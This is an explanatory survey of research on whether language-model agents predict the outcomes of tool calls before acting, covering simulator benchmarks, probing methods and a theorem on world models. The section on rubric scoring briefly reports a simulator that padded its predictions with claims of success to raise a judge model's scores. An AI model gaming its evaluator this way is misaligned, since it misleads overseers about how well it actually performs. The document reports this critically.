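# Whether language-model agents internally anticipate the results of tool calls and actions

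## What would it mean for an agent to anticipate a result?

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a web search, a shell command or a click. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next action. Companies and researchers use such agents to repair software, operate websites and query databases.

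An agent could choose its actions in two ways. It could predict what each possible action would do and choose based on those predictions. Or it could go straight from what it has read to an action that usually fits, and find out what happens when the result arrives. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of the field by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), argues that many current agents "remain largely reactive".

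An agent's commands alone often can't show whether it anticipates their results. An agent that always lists a directory before deleting anything in it looks careful, but it may only be copying transcripts by engineers who thought ahead. Roboticists and psychologists faced this problem long before it arose for language models. *Anticipations, Brains, Individual and Social Behavior* (Butz, Sigaud and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes explicitly anticipatory systems, whose behaviour depends on representations of the future, from reactive systems whose control rules are good enough to make them look foresighted.

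### One turn of the loop

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, gives the example of a user asking an agent about the weather in Vienna. The model starts from a history containing the request, a description of the available tools, and everything that has happened so far. It may write some reasoning before it writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format, here the function name "get_weather" and the location "Vienna". The model cannot run the call itself, so the application around it executes the call against a weather service and appends the returned data, called the observation or result, to the history. The model then answers the user or makes another call. Documentation from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the same process as a "while" loop in the application developer's code.

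Turn *t* begins with a history *h*. The model adds reasoning and an action *a*, and the environment returns an observation *o*. Appending the reasoning, *a* and *o* to *h* gives the next history. The question is whether the model internally represents *o* before it commits to *a*, and whether that representation affects which *a* it picks.

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program running the model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. At each token, every layer of the model computes a long vector of numbers called a hidden state. The computation at later tokens can use the hidden states of earlier ones, so what the model computes while reading an error message can help it write the fix forty tokens later.

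### Why the question is open

Developers first train a language model to predict a large body of text, which includes many terminal logs, tutorials and forum posts that show commands with their outputs or error messages. To predict this text well, the model has to learn which outputs tend to follow which commands. For example, after a command to list a directory that doesn't exist, the next line is likely to include "No such file or directory".

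The program that runs an agent has to keep the model from writing tool results itself. A teaching notebook from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, stops the model at the label "Observation:" so that the real result can be inserted there. Without such a stop, the model may continue and make up a result.

A model that can continue a finished call with a plausible output has some ability to anticipate results, but by that point it has already chosen the call. To choose by results, it would need to compare the likely outputs of different calls before writing any of them. Hu and Shu (2023), in *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models*, express the difference in two formulas. A language model gives P(next word | preceding words). A world model gives T(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability of each next state *s′* given the current state *s* and an action *a*. Planning means running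 T forward for several actions and keeping the best action. Ordinary text generation doesn't require this kind of planning, since a model can write a call based on which calls tend to follow similar histories.

Further training for agent work usually does little to close the gap. Developers take transcripts of successful agents and adjust the model to make them more probable. The quantity they push down is the loss, which is large where the model gave low probability to the token that actually came next. By convention they count it only on the tokens the agent wrote. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, write the choice as a single weight λ:

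loss = −(Σ log p over action tokens + λ · Σ log p over observation tokens) / (number of action tokens + λ · number of observation tokens)

Standard practice is to set λ = 0, so the model reads the observations as context but is not trained to predict them. Observations make up about 45% of the tokens in the 50,000 terminal transcripts that Zhang and colleagues used.

The convention is reasonable, partly because a deployed agent never has to write an observation. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a database agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), applies the same mask. It argues that a loss on returned rows would reward the model for memorising one database's contents and would add tokens the model never chose to the training signal.

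Work by Zhang and colleagues counts against assuming that training a model to act also maintains its ability to predict results. In Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, they compared the direction of the training update that would improve the model's actions with the direction that would improve its predictions of terminal output. The two largely agreed at first, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 (1 would be perfect agreement), but within 10 to 20 of the 781 training steps the similarity had fallen to the level of noise. By the end, the model trained only on actions predicted terminal output worse than the original model did. The study used small models and one synthetic corpus, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger agents.

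None of this rules out anticipation. Rewarding an agent for finishing tasks favours good choices, and forecasting results is one way to make them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) point out in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that the loss at a late token also adjusts what the model computes at earlier tokens, because the model uses those computations at the late token. Loss on the agent's later actions could in principle also reward an early guess at the result. This incentive looks weak, though, because the true result is already in the history when the model chooses the later action, so it has little use for its guess.

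### Four things that pass for anticipation

People who say that an agent "predicts" results may mean any of four things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

*Simulation ability* is how well a model predicts an observation when prompted or trained to do so. It is measured by giving the model a state and an action, then comparing its prediction with what the environment actually returned. A high score shows that the model can make such predictions on request, but leaves open whether it does so while working on a task.

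A *stated forecast* is a prediction that the agent writes down before acting. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate agents' environments, gives an example involving Postfix, a mail server. The model predicted in its reasoning that changing the mail-routing table would not be enough, because Postfix rejects unknown recipients before it consults that table, so it changed the list of known recipients instead. On terminal tasks, 78.3% of the explicit predictions in that model's reasoning were right, compared with 69.9% before the training. These figures cover only the turns in which a model wrote a prediction.

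In the Postfix case, the forecast looks like the reason for the edit, but it could also be a justification for an edit the model had already chosen. *SPORK* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up agents, gives some reason to suspect this. It made the model Qwen3-32B write a tool call almost at once, with hardly any reasoning, and the tool named in that call predicted the tool the model went on to use across five benchmarks. A forecast that the model writes after that point may come too late to affect the choice. But the tool's name is only a coarse part of that choice. Both Postfix edits could go through the same shell tool, and the forecast was about which file to change.

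A *latent forecast* is information about a coming result that researchers can decode from a model's hidden states before the result arrives. They usually decode it with a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states from many turns, each labeled with what happened next (for example, whether the command failed). They then test the probe on turns it has not seen. A common score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random failure above a random success, where 0.5 is chance.

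A well-known problem with probes is that the classifier can infer the result itself, even if the model has not. If a command contains a misspelt path, the hidden state will probably encode the spelling, and a probe can learn that odd spellings go with errors even if the model has not made that connection. A probe's score therefore means little without a baseline, such as a similar classifier trained only on the text of the command.

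Even a sound probe doesn't show why the information is there. Wu and colleagues distinguish *pre-caching*, in which the model computes something now because it will be useful later, from *breadcrumbs*, in which computation for the present token happens to help later ones too. They trained models in which the loss on later tokens could not influence earlier computation, and measured how much worse these models did. On an artificial task that required preparing numbers in advance, the altered models failed. In one setting their error was 1.26, the same as always answering zero, against 0.0074 for ordinary training. On natural language, the small model GPT-2 did only slightly worse, which suggests breadcrumbs, but pre-caching was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. A result decoded from an agent's hidden states could likewise be a breadcrumb, a by-product of parsing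 the command that no later step uses.

An agent's plans can also be mistaken for anticipation of results. Most research on whether language models plan ahead concerns the model's own future words. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), for example, measures how far the computation before a token already reflects the tokens the model will write after it. The *SPORK* result also concerns the model's own output. Information about what the model will write is closer to an intention than to a forecast, because the model produces those words itself, whereas whether a test suite passes depends on the repository. In practice, plans and results tend to go together. If agents usually run the tests once the work seems finished, a probe that detects "about to finish" will predict "tests pass" fairly well, even if it detects no expectation about the tests.

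An *action-guiding forecast* is a stated or latent forecast that, when changed with all else fixed, changes the action in the matching direction. A correlation between forecasts and actions cannot establish this, because a hard task may produce both a pessimistic forecast and a cautious action without either influencing the other. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) sets out the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between P(*y* | *x*), which is how often *y* occurs when *x* is observed, and P(*y* | do(*x*)), which is how often *y* occurs when someone sets *x* from outside. To learn whether a forecast guides action, researchers have to set the forecast themselves.

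Such an intervention can be a single sentence added to the agent's reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) cut an agent's reasoning off at 240 points, added one of three remarks, and made the agent act immediately. The remarks said that the agent's second-choice action was correct, that its first choice was correct, or something neutral in similar words that named no action. The neutral remark changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases, so studies without such a control will attribute some changes to a remark's content that were caused by the interruption itself. The other two remarks were about which action was correct, and an agent could follow them without having any view about results, so a test of forecasts has to change what the agent expects to happen.

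### The swap test

Psychologists have a similar test for animals and people. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, define an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive to changes both in what it causes and in how much the outcome is worth. If a rat's lever-pressing is goal-directed, the rat should press less when the lever stops delivering food or when the rat no longer wants the food.

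The same idea carries over to a coding agent. The following case is invented, along the lines of an illustration by Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, a method for training coding agents to predict results. One test in a repository fails. The agent can edit a shared function that several other parts of the program call, or it can add a default argument, which leaves existing calls alone. Suppose it has these forecasts:

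| Option | Target test passes | Other tests survive | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the shared function | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Add a default argument | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The last column is the product of the two before it, which assumes that the two outcomes are independent. They probably aren't, but this doesn't affect the ranking, because the chance of both must lie between 0.2 and 0.3 for the shared edit and between 0.7 and 0.8 for the default argument.

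An agent that uses these forecasts to choose adds the default argument. An agent with no forecasts might do the same if programmers in its training data usually did. If we swap the two rows of forecasts and change nothing else, the shared edit has 0.8 and 0.9. An agent guided by the forecasts should then edit the shared function, while a purely reactive agent will still add the default argument.

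Researchers can also exchange one column at a time. Exchanging only the "other tests" figures puts the shared edit ahead, 0.81 to 0.24. Exchanging only the "target test" figures puts the default argument ahead by the same margin, and an agent that weighs both columns should still choose it. An agent that considers only the target test would choose the shared edit at first (0.9 against 0.8) and switch when the target figures are exchanged.

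The psychologists' other change, to what the outcome is worth, can help distinguish an agent that anticipates the result from one that has only a learned score marking shared edits as bad. Butz and colleagues call the second case payoff anticipation and distinguish it from anticipation of a state. The swap can miss this difference because reversing the scores would also reverse the choice. But suppose the user mentions that the other tests are obsolete and only the target test matters. An agent with the full table can work out at once that the shared edit is now better, while an agent with only a score lacks the information to do so.

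A choice that reverses is much easier to interpret than one that stays the same. Suppose an intervention raises the agent's forecast that the other tests survive the shared edit from 0.3 to 0.7. The product is then 0.63, still below 0.72, so an agent that follows its forecasts perfectly will do what it did before. Its choice will change only if the forecast passes 0.8. Experiments on people have the same difficulty. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that when experimenters fail to make an outcome unattractive enough, they wrongly classify goal-directed actions as habits. Balleine and Dezfouli add that a subject may fail such a test through confusion or forgetfulness. An agent could also lose track of a number it wrote two thousand tokens earlier.

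A reversal is weaker evidence of anticipation when researchers supplied the forecast. If they write the table into the agent's text and the agent follows it, they have shown only that it can use a forecast it is given. Many agents could probably do that, including ones that never forecast unprompted. To show that an agent acts on its own anticipations, researchers have to find a forecast it made unprompted, in its reasoning or its hidden states, and change that one.

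## How accurately can language models predict what an environment will return?

An agent can't anticipate results that its model can't predict, so it helps to know how well language models predict results when asked. Researchers have measured this in household games, online shops, terminals and code repositories, mostly because they want cheap simulators for training agents.

### The prediction task

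The predictor receives the history *h* and the agent's next action *a*, and writes a prediction *ô* of the observation *o*:

*ô* = *f*(*h*, *a*)

Researchers usually strip the agent's reasoning from *h* because the environment never receives it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible observation, but most studies sample a single prediction and score only that. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the model's probabilities reflect how uncertain a result is.

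In some studies, models predict the complete next observation, and in others only what changes. Li and colleagues explain in their survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, that a web page can be thousands of tokens long, while a click changes only a few elements. Web agents that simulate their options before choosing one therefore often predict only the change.

A predictor's accuracy depends heavily on what it is allowed to know. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a house, an agent that has not opened a drawer doesn't know what is in it. A language model that simulates the game for that agent may have the drawer's contents in its prompt. Its accuracy then measures how well it applies the rules of the game, which is easier than predicting the result with only the agent's information.

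### Four ways to score a prediction

Exact match counts a prediction as right only if it is identical to the real observation. It therefore counts paraphrases as wrong, even though "the drawer is empty" and "there is nothing in the drawer" describe the same state. It can also overstate how well a model predicts changes, because many actions change nothing and a predictor that copies the current state gets all of those right.

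For this reason, an early test on text games reported accuracy separately for steps that changed the game's state and steps that didn't. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the full state of a game as a structured record and asked for the next state. GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 59.9% of the steps that changed the state. At that rate, it would get ten in a row right less than 1% of the time. *RLVR-World* (2025) later trained a model on the same data by reinforcement learning, but that model still predicted only 33.1% of the changed states correctly, compared with 73.6% of the unchanged ones.

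Word overlap is a looser measure. It is usually scored with F1, which combines the share of predicted words that appear in the real observation with the share of real words that appear in the prediction. In an invented example, the real output is "File config.yaml not found in /etc/app" and the model predicts "File config.yaml found in /etc/app". All five predicted words are in the real output, and five of the six real words are in the prediction, so F1 is 0.91, even though the prediction is wrong about the one important fact, whether the file was found.

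Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *PatchWorld* that this weakness affects how many tasks an agent completes. They gave one agent different predictors and let it compare the predicted results of its options before acting. A fine-tuned language model had the best word overlap, with an F1 of 0.85, but the agent using it completed only 63.5% of its tasks. The same agent completed 76.4% with a simple program that scored 0.57. The gap was widest in a web shop, where the agent completed 22.6% of tasks with the language model and 58.5% with the program. To help an agent choose, a prediction must be right about what differs between the options, which may be a few words in a long page.

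A graded rubric better measures whether a prediction has the right meaning. In AgentWorldBench, the benchmark that comes with *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a second language model compares each prediction with the real observation and marks it from 1 to 5 for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The benchmark rescales the average to run from 0 to 100. The judge is instructed to require an exact match for text that follows from the history, such as the result of a calculation, but to accept any plausible value in the right format for a timestamp or the version number of a preinstalled compiler.

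A well-formatted prediction with false contents still gets some credit under the rubric, so a score of 58 doesn't mean that 58% of the predictions were right. Three different judge models gave different scores but ranked the tested models in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99), so comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute scores. Scores can also rise without any gain in accuracy. During training, the Qwen simulator began adding remarks to its predictions that the operation had succeeded and every field was correctly filled in, and these remarks raised its scores.

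Replay ignores wording altogether. An agent carries out a task inside the simulator, and researchers then run the same sequence of actions in the real environment to see whether the task succeeds there too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), a group that shares several members with the survey's authors, turn this into a ratio in *From Word to World*:

consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate when the agent works in the real environment from the start

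A ratio of 1 means that the agent lost nothing by acting on simulated results. The ratio covers only the actions the agent took, and simulation errors that didn't affect the task don't change it. It also becomes erratic when successes are rare. For example, GPT-4o-mini completes about 6% of the shopping tasks in the real environment, and its ratio on those tasks is 0.16 with one simulator and zero with another.

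### Text games, a web shop and tool responses

*From Word to World* compares prompted and fine-tuned models in five environments. ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and TextWorld (a text adventure) follow fixed rules. WebShop is a simulated shopping site, and StableToolBench is a large collection of API calls and their responses. To fine-tune the models, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o act as the agent and recorded 40,000 episodes in each of the first three environments and 70,000 in WebShop, including both failures and successes. For StableToolBench, they used 160,000 existing call-response pairs. The table shows some of their exact-match results, in percent.

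| Predictor | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 | 48.9 |

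Giving GPT-5 three examples nearly doubles its score on ALFWorld. The examples probably showed it how the game phrases its replies rather than how cupboards and fridges work. Exact-match scoring requires the model to reproduce that phrasing, so the scores without examples probably understate what these models know about the consequences of actions.

On StableToolBench, no prompted model matched a single response exactly, and their word overlap with the real responses stayed below 14%. A small fine-tuned model matched almost half of the responses exactly, with a word overlap of 79%. Its accuracy was still rising at 160,000 training pairs, whereas accuracy on the games levelled off at about 20,000 episodes. A household game has few enough rules for a model to learn them all, but each programming interface has its own formats and data, which a model needs to have seen before.

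The simulator scored near-perfectly on ALFWorld and SciWorld, but Li and colleagues had given it the hidden initial state, including lines stating that a certain closed cabinet holds a dish sponge. When the agent opened that cabinet, the simulator only had to look up the answer. It had no such description in TextWorld, so its 70.6% there is closer to what a player could foresee, although exact-match scoring lowers that figure by rejecting paraphrases. In ALFWorld, agents succeeded about as often in the simulator as in the real game even with new layouts and new types of room, so memorised floor plans don't explain the result there.

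The replay results show a clearer difference between the environments. Averaged over seven agents, the success rate on ALFWorld was 61.5% in the real game and 59.2% for replayed actions, a consistency ratio of 0.96. On WebShop the two figures were 30.2% and 20.1%, a ratio of 0.67. One explanation for the lower ratio is that the WebShop simulator has to invent the products that a search returns, and the agent then acts on that invented list. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by starting the simulation from real search results. The ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1, so the simulator had learned how the shop works and was mainly missing its list of products.

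If each prediction has a 79% chance of being exactly right and errors are independent, five predictions in a row are all right only 31% of the time. The replayed actions still kept two thirds of the successes (a ratio of 0.67), so many of the prediction errors probably didn't affect the purchase.

The simulators also did worse with weaker agents. In one SciWorld experiment, Li and colleagues trained a simulator on 4,000 episodes by GPT-4o alone, and GPT-4o-mini's consistency ratio in it was 0.49. When the 4,000 episodes came from four different agents, the ratio rose to 0.81. GPT-4o-mini completes few of these tasks, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but a plausible explanation for the difference is that a competent agent takes few pointless or mistaken actions, so a simulator trained only on its transcripts learns little about what such actions lead to. This matters for anticipation because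 an agent that chooses actions by their predicted results has to predict the results of both bad and good actions.

### Seven kinds of environment

The environments in *From Word to World* are small compared with those that agents face in practical use. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, published in June 2026, covers seven domains: tool servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools), web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. For the last three, it uses a structured text description of the screen instead of an image.

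The Qwen team trained two simulators, with 35 and 397 billion parameters, on more than ten million recorded episodes. Training had three stages:

1. *Continued pretraining.* The model learned to predict the environment's responses, the very tokens that agent training normally leaves out of the loss. The team also added texts on law, medicine, finance and other fields, since simulating a hospital's software takes some medical knowledge. Where a tool merely repeated its input, they kept only 5% of the tokens in the loss.
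2. *Supervised fine-tuning.* The model learned to reason in writing before each prediction, from 7,094 selected examples.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* A judge model's marks made up 90% of the reward, and programs that checked specific facts made up the other 10%.

AgentWorldBench tests the result on 2,170 turns from real episodes, in which five strong agents worked on tasks from nine established benchmarks. These are some of the scores on its scale of 0 to 100:

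| Model | MCP tools | Search | Terminal | Software | Web | Desktop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 68.2 | 37.8 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 51.0 | 67.9 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 51.8 | 68.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9 | 29.3 | 57.5 | 64.6 | 51.4 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.9 | 35.1 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 54.7 | 66.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 64.8 | 36.7 | 54.0 | 65.6 | 49.6 | 65.9 | 56.4 |
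| Qwen3.5-397B (before simulator training) | 68.3 | 30.8 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 48.6 | 60.9 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.1 | 30.2 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 52.8 | 66.9 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (before simulator training) | 57.9 | 26.0 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 47.1 | 56.3 | 47.7 |

The average includes Android, where the leading models score about 60. Newer models than these now exist and may do better.

The larger Qwen simulator ranks first, but by less than half a point. Its training also gave it an advantage the other companies' models did not have, because it was rewarded for scoring well on the same five criteria that the benchmark uses. Comparing each Qwen model with its own earlier version shows the effect of the training more directly. The smaller model gained 8.7 points and the larger one 4.0, with no gain on MCP tools.

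Some of what the simulators learn carries over between domains. In a separate experiment, the team ran the reinforcement learning on terminal episodes alone. Scores rose by 14.2 points for terminal, 11.5 for software, 11.8 for search and 5.0 for MCP tools. The team concludes that the model learned general facts about how environments respond, such as how errors propagate. It may also have learned which kinds of output the judge scores highly, which would raise scores in every domain.

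GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 come within a point of the specialist without this simulator training. People also run these models as agents, so an agent's own model can predict results about as well as a dedicated simulator, at least when it is prompted for a prediction and can reason before answering.

That reasoning can be long. In one terminal example, the Qwen simulator had to predict the output of a command that fetches a page from a local server and passes it to a program that formats JSON data. It inferred that Node.js was not installed, so the server had never started and nothing was listening on the port. The fetch would fail silently, the formatter would receive empty input, and the output would be a particular Python error. Across 129 such reasoning traces, the model wrote "Wait!" 1,347 times, about ten times per prediction. An agent that compared four commands this way would have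 to write four of these traces before acting.

### Predicting what code does

Programs follow exact rules, so a model can often work out a program's output from its code alone. *CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, presents a 32-billion-parameter model trained on records of running Python code. Each record alternates between a line of code and the values of the local variables after it runs. If `x` is 3 and the next line is `y = x * 2`, the model has to predict that `y` is now 6. The team collected records for more than 120 million functions. The records leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as files it writes.

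On CruxEval, which tests whether a model can state what a short Python function returns for given inputs, the model was right 66.6% of the time when it answered immediately. It reached 87.7% when it wrote out the variables line by line. Free reasoning in ordinary language raised accuracy to 94.3%, but used about 1,160 tokens per answer instead of about 500. In a harder test, the model had to say whether a program ever stops. It scored 37% when it answered directly, worse than the 50% it would have got by always answering "yes", and 94% when it reasoned first. Qwen3-32B also reached 94% with reasoning.

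Much of a model's ability to predict what code does depends on working through the steps in text. An agent that issues a command without this reasoning can rely only on immediate prediction, which is less accurate.

Predicting what code will output is much harder for a repository than for a short function, because the output of a test may depend on thousands of lines in other files. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) built a simulator for agents that repair real software. The simulator actually reads, searches and edits files, because these operations take little compute and invented file contents would badly mislead the agent. It uses a language model only when the agent runs code, to predict the printed output, error messages and exit code.

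To measure the simulator, they kept the agent the same and changed only where the output of its code runs came from. They then tested the final repairs for real, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

| Source of the execution results | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Real execution | 68.4% |
| Trained simulator, 72 billion parameters | 60.2% |
| GLM-4.7, a general model | 59.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, the agent's own model | 56.2% |
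| Trained simulator, 32 billion parameters | 55.2% |

In the best case, replacing every real result with a prediction lowered the agent's score by only 8 points. But the comparison didn't include a run in which the agent received no execution results, real or predicted. A good agent can solve some of these tasks just by reading and editing, so the table doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

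Sun and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a finished repair would pass all its tests. The best version was right 77.0% of the time. Its precision and recall imply that about 55% of the repairs passed, so always predicting a pass would have scored about 55%.

The prompts for both simulators included the correct repair, which agents don't get to see. The simulators could therefore predict whether the tests would pass partly by comparing the agent's repair with the correct one. This makes the 77% figure a poor guide to how well an agent could judge its own work in advance, and it is probably too high.

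### Results that no model could know

Part of what an environment returns depends on information that is nowhere in the history. Suppose a tool returns a code that is equally likely to be any of *b* values, whatever has happened before. If a predictor guesses value *x* with probability *q*(*x*), its chance of being right is

Σ *q*(*x*) · (1/*b*) = 1/*b*

because the *q*(*x*) add up to 1. No amount of training or reasoning can raise this. For results that are not equally likely, the ceiling is the probability of the likeliest one. If a test fails at random 30% of the time, no one can predict its outcome with more than 70% accuracy.

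*What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026) proves a related limit for a chain of actions. In its task, a controller performs *N* operations, each of which succeeds only if the controller picks the option that matches a hidden code. The environment draws new codes after every operation and shows them only some of the time. If there are *b* possible codes and the controller can see the codes for *v* of the operations, its chance of finishing is at most *b*^−(*N*−*v*). With eight operations, four possible codes and only the first one visible, that is 4^−7, or 1 in 16,384. The paper tests this limit only with hand-written programs, not language models. A program that tracked the state perfectly finished every task when it could calculate the new codes from public updates, and none when the environment drew them in secret.

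Ordinary tool results mix predictable and unpredictable parts. After a commit, the version-control program Git prints the number of files changed, which follows from the history, and an identifier that often has seven hexadecimal digits, which allows about 268 million possibilities. Even a model that understands the commit perfectly will therefore almost never predict the output exactly.

Hidden information probably accounts for much of the low search scores on AgentWorldBench, where no model reached 38. The prompt doesn't contain the live web, so a model has only what it learned about it in training. Hidden information also makes accuracy a poor measure of anticipation for actions that gather information. An agent runs a search to get information it lacks, but it may still correctly predict that one query will probably find the answer and another won't, which is enough to choose between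 them. In the earlier example of the two repairs, the agent likewise needed only the odds that the tests would pass, not the text of the test report. Almost none of the studies above score how well models estimate such odds.

### From simulating to acting

The evidence from prompted models is the most relevant to agents. When GPT-5.4 or Claude predicts a terminal's output well on request, it uses the same weights that choose commands when it works as an agent. A fine-tuned simulator is a separate model, so its accuracy shows only that such a predictor can be trained.

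An experiment in *CWM* shows that a model can get much better at predicting results without getting better at acting. The team trained several versions of a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. Adding records of running Python code raised the share of function outputs the model predicted correctly from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved as an agent went from 18.6% to 18.4%, a difference of one task in 500. Then adding recordings of agents at work raised the agent score to 22.1%, while output prediction barely changed.

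The model may have gained an ability that it didn't use when choosing actions. Predicting what short functions return may also be the wrong skill for repairing a repository, or prediction may add little when an agent can run the code and read the answer. Simulation scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because they only measure predictions that a model was asked to make.

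## Must a capable agent have learned what its actions do?

We can ask what an agent must have learned in order to succeed, instead of asking a model for predictions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent that keeps looking at its surroundings and reacting to them needs no internal copy of them. A tool-using agent that runs a command, reads the output and reacts fits this description well.

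Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how likely each action is to lead to each result.

### The theorem

The environment in the proof has a finite number of states. In state *s*, action *a* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability *p*. The agent always sees the complete state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.

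A goal is a chain of sub-goals, each a state or action to bring about now, at the next step, or eventually. The number of sub-goals in the chain is the goal's depth. A goal can also include a choice between chains. In an example by Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to some depth, it only has to satisfy

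P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds)

For example, an agent with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent works internally or how it was trained.

Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate *p̂* of each probability, with an error of at most

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( *p*(1 − *p*) / (*m*(1 − δ)) )

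Here *m* is the number of times the goals require the agent to repeat the action, so the goals have a depth of 2*m* + 1. The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

### Reading a probability from choices

Suppose an agent can run a download that succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise times out. (The example is invented.) An investigator doesn't know this number and can't look inside the agent. She gives it a goal with two options:

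- press the left button, then run the download ten times with at most *k* successes; or
- press the right button, then run it ten times with more than *k* successes.

The buttons do nothing except reveal which option the agent has chosen. The investigator repeats the question with larger and larger values of *k*. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so the best possible chances are:

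| *k* | At most *k* successes | More than *k* successes | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at *k* = 7, so the investigator estimates *p* as 7/10. This estimate is exactly right partly by luck, since any *p* between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch.

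An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse option whenever its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving estimates from 0.6 to 0.8. The formula allows an error of 0.20 with ten downloads and 0.02 with 1,000. With 1,000 downloads, the error in *p* would be at most 0.05 even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one.

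Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. As the agents' training data grew from 500 to 10,000 steps, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from about 0.16 to 0.03. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, a case in which the theorem gives no useful guarantee. However, these agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to exist, but doesn't test whether agents of other designs have one.

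### Agents with only immediate goals

The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent can choose perfectly among goals due at the next step while its choices put no limit on any *p*. Their proof uses an environment in which every action has the same consequences. Every choice is then equally good, so we can't tell from the agent's choices whether a result has a probability of 0.1 or 0.9.

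Where actions do differ, such an agent still needs to know only which one is most likely to produce the desired result, not how likely it is to do so. Many of the forecasts at issue in tool use cover only one step, such as whether an edit will make a test pass. An agent could choose the better of two edits from a learned ranking, and the theorem wouldn't require it to have a probability for either.

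### Do language-model agents meet the conditions?

*Qwen-AgentWorld* cites the theorem as proof that general agents need world models. It also cites the theorem to claim that an agent able to predict feedback before acting can in principle do no worse than one that can't. The theorem doesn't support this second claim, because it shows that a competent agent must have learned what its actions do, not that prediction makes an agent competent. The claim is still plausible, because an agent can ignore a prediction it doesn't need. In practice, though, predictions take time, and wrong ones can mislead the agent.

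Language-model agents break several of the theorem's assumptions. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes that an agent usually receives partial observations of a hidden state and acts on the history of those observations. A terminal agent sees what its commands print, but not every file and process on the machine. It also usually picks its words partly at random, whereas the agent in the theorem always makes the same choice in the same situation.

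*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. The version for random choices requires δ to be below one half. Otherwise the agent could choose between the two buttons by tossing a coin. It would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would give the investigator no information.

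The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. Cifuentes points out that after the first choice, an agent can meet the proof's goals by moving at random until it has tried the action often enough. It needs to know which option is likelier, but it doesn't need to know how to navigate, and it may not notice when it reaches the goal. The result also depends on defining goals by the true state. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know the probabilities. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the probabilities, so nobody could recover them from the agent's choices.

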